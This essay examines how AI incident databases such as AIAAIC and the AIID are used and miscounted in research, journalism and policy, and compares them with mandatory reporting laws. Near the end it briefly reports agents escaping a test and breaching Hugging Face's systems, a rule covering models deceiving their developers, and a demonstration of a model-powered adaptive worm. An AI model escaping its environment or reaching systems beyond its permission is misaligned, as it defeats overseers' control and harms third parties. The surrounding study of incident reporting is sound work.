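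In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) filled the gaps differently, by imagining and coding the worst case when a report did not show whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significant harm. This method lets researchers compare every incident, but the counts include harms that may never have happened. AIAAIC's "potential" label would have separated these from harms known to have occurred.

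The researchers combined incidents from AIAAIC and the AIID and filtered them by hand to 499 in which generative AI was at fault, so the study is only partly AIAAIC research. They also substantially revised AIAAIC's taxonomy, merging it with an earlier one for generative AI. They made privacy a category of its own, using Lee and colleagues' risks, and added a harm called "overburdening ecosystems", such as when a flood of AI-written submissions led magazines to close their online portals. The final list had 41 harms in 12 categories.

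Two researchers coded the incidents and resolved all disagreements by discussion. They recorded at most two harms per incident, choosing the most severe when there were more. Impersonation or identity theft was coded most often, with 108 cases, followed by political manipulation or interference with 95. Physical harms appeared only nine times. Because of the limit, a less severe harm could be common in the sample and still have a low count.

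Li and colleagues also coded the failures behind each harm. Problems with how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents (60%), and 198 (40%) involved malicious use. They therefore argue for prioritising responsible use, public disclosure and AI literacy, along with careful regulation. Hadan and colleagues, who traced 58% of their cases to organisations, call for outside enforcement and audits.

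The contrast comes partly from the different samples and partly from the coding rules. Li and colleagues looked for the technical or user issue that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, which in a deepfake scam is usually the scammer's conduct. Hadan and colleagues could also blame a social media platform for having no effective policy on AI content. Both approaches are reasonable, but a policymaker who quotes either percentage should know how far back in the chain of causes the coders looked.

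Most of the harm recorded in the generative AI study was to people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 AI incidents and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues contrast the two findings and suggest that generative AI does harm in a different way. That is plausible, but the earlier study used language models to classify incidents, so the difference in method may account for some of the gap.

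Li and colleagues note that both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as the devaluation of human creativity, tend to be missing. They add that sensational subjects like deepfakes may be over-reported. Companies, meanwhile, have little reason to publicise problems they find during development, and people may hide their use of AI at work. The researchers describe their analysis of failures and harms as "strictly correlative".

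### Comparing sectors

Only AIAAIC has a sector column, so researchers who combine it with the AIID have to code the sector of every AIID incident themselves. Like AIAAIC's editors, they must choose between the industry that made a system and the one that used it. Sometimes neither fits, as in the seven cases Hadan and colleagues found in which students used AI to make nude images of classmates or school staff. The schools had neither built nor deployed the systems, though education is the obvious label.

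Researchers can use sectors without relying on their totals by comparing the kinds of problem that arise in each. Burema and colleagues did this in 2023 with 125 incidents from policing, education, politics, healthcare and the car industry. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, the study found that some ethical issues occurred across sectors, while others grew out of a sector's existing structures and activities. An average of 25 cases per sector is enough to find such differences, but too few to estimate reliably how common each problem is.

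Sectors' shares of the whole repository are even harder to interpret. Automotive cases made up nearly one in ten of the incidents that Agarwal and Nene counted. Car crashes happen in public and often leave a police record, while a patient or job applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved. The repository also doesn't record how many AI systems each sector uses, so even complete reporting would not show which sector has the highest failure rate.

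## Citing counts and cases in policy and journalism

Outside research, the repository is best known for having 26 times as many new cases for 2021 as for 2012. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023), a chapter of that year's AI Index, reported this ratio. The chapter's chart shows 260 new cases for 2021. It gives no figure for 2012, but the ratio implies about 10.

The chapter's summary put this under the heading "The number of incidents concerning the misuse of AI is rapidly rising". That claims more than the data support, because many AIAAIC entries concern malfunctions or disputed business practices, which few people would call misuse. The chapter also described the cases as "newly reported", but some date from 2012, seven years before AIAAIC started. Its editors must have added the early cases retrospectively, from whatever coverage they could still find.

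### Which cautions the press kept

Ngo cautioned that the rise probably reflected growing awareness of misuse as well as wider use of AI, and that older incidents might be underreported because tracking had improved. Ngo also noted that the chart left out 2022 because AIAAIC's vetting takes a long time.

The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) included all three cautions. Virtualization Review's *From Deepfakes to Facial Recognition* (2023) kept the one about awareness but left out the one about older incidents. It noted that the data was at least two years old but didn't mention the vetting. Stanford HAI's own web summary, *Technical AI Ethics*, kept only the caution about awareness. It illustrated the rise with a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the monitoring of US prisoners' phone calls. Both are listed as 2022 cases, and the count excludes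 that year.

The caution about older incidents matters most for the ratio, because its starting number is so small that the result depends heavily on how hard someone searched for old cases. The Index does not include this calculation, but if AIAAIC's editors had found ten more cases from 2012, the ratio would fall from 26 to 13. Finding only three more would reduce it to 20. Ten more cases from 2021 would raise it only to 27.

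Even a 13-fold rise over nine years would mean growth of about 33% a year, compared with about 44% for a 26-fold rise. Recorded cases clearly increased a great deal, but "26 times" is far too precise a measure of how much AI incidents increased.

### The change of database

A year later, the Index took its incident count from the AIID instead. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% from the year before, which implies about 93 for 2022. It also reported that incidents had grown "over twentyfold" since 2013. A reader who remembered the 26-fold rise could easily mistake this for an update of the same series, though both the database and the starting year had changed.

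| Year | AIAAIC, in the 2023 Index | AIID, in later editions |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 10 (implied) | Under 100 |
| 2021 | 260 | Under 100 |
| 2022 | Left out | About 93 (implied) |
| 2023 | – | 123 |
| 2024 | – | 233 |
| 2025 | – | 362 |

Joining the two columns would show incidents falling 64%, from 260 in 2021 to 93 in 2022 (the percentage is again calculated from the published figures). The drop comes entirely from changing databases, since the AIID's own count for 2021 was below 100 and shows no such fall.

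Reuel's passage on incidents gives no reason for the switch and mentions AIAAIC only in a footnote, as another database. The AI Index's *Responsible AI* (2026), the source of the figures for 2024 and 2025, says it has stayed with the AIID because of its "reliability and stable incident records". That may also have been the reason in 2024. The same chapter acknowledges that the AIID's manual review is slow and that its coverage favours English-language media and highly visible cases. The AIID's records are not fixed either, since it keeps updating its totals for past years.

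Our World in Data's popular chart, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), avoids joining the two series by using AIID figures for every year from 2012 to 2024. But its title still refers to "controversies", which the AIID does not set out to collect, and its subtitle still gives the same two examples as the 2023 Index. A journalist who copied the title would misdescribe the data, even though the chart names its source correctly.

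### What a rising count measures

Recent counts from other databases have also risen sharply. The AIID's total grew by 55% between 2024 and 2025. The OECD's AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID had for the whole of 2025. Because the two databases' counts differ so widely, a count means little unless the writer names its source.

None of these counts has a denominator. The OECD notes on the AIM website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share suggests that some of the rise in news-based counts comes from growth in AI news overall. It does not show that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news depends on investment, product launches and much else.

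A survey can do better than a repository count because it also covers organisations that had no incident. The AI Index and McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025. In both years, 8% of organisations reported incidents, but among those, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Companies may fail to notice incidents or prefer not to admit them, and the survey excluded China. Still, the results suggest that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations but did not spread to a larger share of organisations, a distinction that a repository total cannot show.

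### Citing individual cases

People who don't need a total also use the repository for examples. The 2023 Index described five cases alongside its chart, giving the technology involved and the month each case was reported to AIAAIC. Ngo warned in a footnote that some of the cases had begun in earlier years. One of the five, listed under the heading of reported incidents, was Midjourney's image generator. The entry covered criticisms over copyright, artists' jobs and privacy, so it was a controversy rather than an incident.

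Agarwal and Nene, who work at a telecommunications centre and a defence institute under two Indian ministries, cited their six cases so that readers can check them. They presented their paper at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The paper's reference list in the ITU's *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) gives each entry's number, its web address and the date they consulted it. The number is useful because AIAAIC's web addresses had changed form since the 2023 Index linked to an entry.

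Citing entries by number also lets others dispute them. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, the same two researchers dispute three more entries. AIAAIC1724 concerns smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, and AIAAIC1695 concerns industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They argue that neither is an AI incident, because no AI application caused the harm. They also think that the third entry, AIAAIC1561, a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, may not meet the OECD's definition.

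Their objection to the first two is reasonable if the purpose is to learn how AI systems fail. But AIAAIC's harm taxonomy includes environmental damage, and a legislator concerned about the AI industry's harms would want to know about the turbines. An entry can therefore be a good example in a debate about data centres even if including it in a count of AI malfunctions would be misleading.

In *When the Algorithm Gets It Wrong*, the lawyer Kim Kyung-jin (2026) retells cases from the AIAAIC record as stories for general readers. The opening section, on hiring, finance and services, has no entry numbers or source notes, so readers cannot tell which details come from AIAAIC, which from the original reports and which from Kim.

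Kim's first story is about Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who applied to about a hundred companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him, and some of the emails arrived at one or three in the morning. Kim then reports that Mobley's lawsuit covers 1.1 billion rejections and calls them "1.1 billion dawn emails", but nothing in the account shows when the other emails arrived. A policy paper that repeated the phrase would be presenting a rhetorical description as a fact about when the emails were sent.

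The same section contains very different kinds of evidence. Mobley's discrimination claim is part of a continuing lawsuit. The tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older applicants, settled with the US employment regulator for $365,000. Bloomberg's test of GPT-3.5 found bias using invented CVs, so no real applicant lost a job. All three are relevant to a debate about hiring software, but anyone citing them should specify which is an allegation, which is a settlement and which is an experiment. An entry number alone does not convey this, so a careful citation also names the court document, study or article behind the entry.

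### A model for reporting systems

Agarwal and Nene also used the repository as a starting point for designing an official reporting system. Their conference paper identified nine gaps in AIAAIC and the AIID and made a recommendation for each. Reporting was voluntary and offered no reward, so they called for sector-specific laws to require or encourage it. Three countries accounted for about 60% of AIAAIC's incidents, so Agarwal and Nene wanted the ITU to lead an effort that would include developing countries. They also proposed auditing the databases regularly and creating separate ones for sectors such as telecoms and electricity, which they thought the existing databases neglected.

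*Standardised schema* turns one of these recommendations, a common structure, into 26 public fields and four confidential ones about the person submitting the report. By its count, AIAAIC already had 18 of the public fields and the AIID had seven. Six were in neither:

- the version of the AI application
- the severity of the incident
- its causes
- property harm
- psychological harm
- human rights harm

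The last three gaps are smaller than they look, because AIAAIC's harm taxonomy has categories for them. The first three are much harder to fill from news reports, so columns for them in the repository would be mostly blank. Standard fields would make databases easier to combine, but someone with access to the system has to supply the missing information.

These papers show that researchers in public bodies have used AIAAIC to make proposals, but not that either ministry or the ITU adopted them or that an AIAAIC entry changed any law.

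### Whether public records are good enough for policy

Defenders of public databases argue that these databases reveal harms that companies miss or keep quiet about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* makes this case for harms spread thinly across many people, which a provider's own monitoring may not detect. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That study concerned faults in running services, so it is better evidence for the limits of automated monitoring than for the value of a news repository. Hadan and colleagues' figures are more relevant to AIAAIC. In their sample, developers, adopters and data holders had disclosed only 6% of cases, though a repository that relies on the press was always likely to have few company disclosures.

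A journalist, researcher or victim has usually exposed a harm before the AIAAIC Repository records it. The repository adds a place where policymakers can find that case together with others like it, though this depends on how well people can search it.

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested this for harms to US workers, using AIM and the AIID but not AIAAIC. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents with seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". The search returned 126 incidents. After reading the reports, Ledford judged 57 of these, fewer than half, to be about AI's effects on labour.

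No single search term worked well. "Workplace" returned the most relevant incidents, but only 22 of the 57. "Scheduling" returned just six incidents, all relevant. "Compensation" returned 33, of which only 11 were relevant, because the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. The true recall of each term was probably lower, since Ledford could not count labour incidents that none of the seven terms returned.

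AIM did have a category for affected workers, which contained 600 US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. But the category also included people who build AI systems, and 35% of its incidents were marked as future threats, compared with 25% in the whole database. The worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, which Ledford suspected was overrepresented because the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage.

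Ledford also found that journalists' framing affected what could be learned from the databases. When Amazon's experimental hiring tool discriminated against women, some journalists blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly described such systems as better than human judgment. Labour was often in the background or missing from reports, so the same incident could look like a labour issue in one article and a technical problem in another. Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed and reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers.

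Applying these numbers to AIAAIC would be wrong. Its sector and issue labels might make labour cases easier to find, and Kim found many there, including an Italian court's ruling against the system Deliveroo used to rank its riders. But AIAAIC also depends on the press, so it almost certainly has the same framing problem. To use it for labour questions, a policymaker would need a check like the one Lee and colleagues made for privacy.

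Ledford's criticism applies most strongly to using these databases to decide which problems deserve priority. It applies less to citing a well-documented case, because one court ruling about a ranking system can show that a harm is possible no matter how many similar cases the databases omit.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Incident-reporting laws can require companies to provide information that journalists cannot obtain. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the European Commission's draft template has fields for a product's identification number, its software version and the likely cause of the failure, with the definitive cause left to a final report. These are largely the fields that Agarwal and Nene found missing.

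The laws cover a much narrower range of events than AIAAIC does, however.

| System | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
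| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AIAAIC | Public incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | None; reporting is voluntary |

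New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, since harms that look minor one at a time can be serious in total. The drawback is the extra work for companies and for the officials who read the reports.

A serious event can also fall outside reporting rules. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned of this and similar incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the breached companies.

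*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responded to New York's new rules by calling for independent reporting that is not limited to the largest developers. One of its examples is a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread between devices. Because the models ran locally, no frontier developer would necessarily see such a worm or have a duty to report it if a criminal released one.

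This leaves many incidents for a public repository to record. The false gun alert at the school near Baltimore, the shop's false facial match and Adobe's use of competitors' images all fall far short of California's definition. The Commission's template focuses on harm to users, but most of the harm that Li and colleagues recorded was to people who had not used the system. Someone who appears in a deepfake, for example, may have no relationship with the company that made the tool, and may have to rely on a journalist or a public database to record the case.
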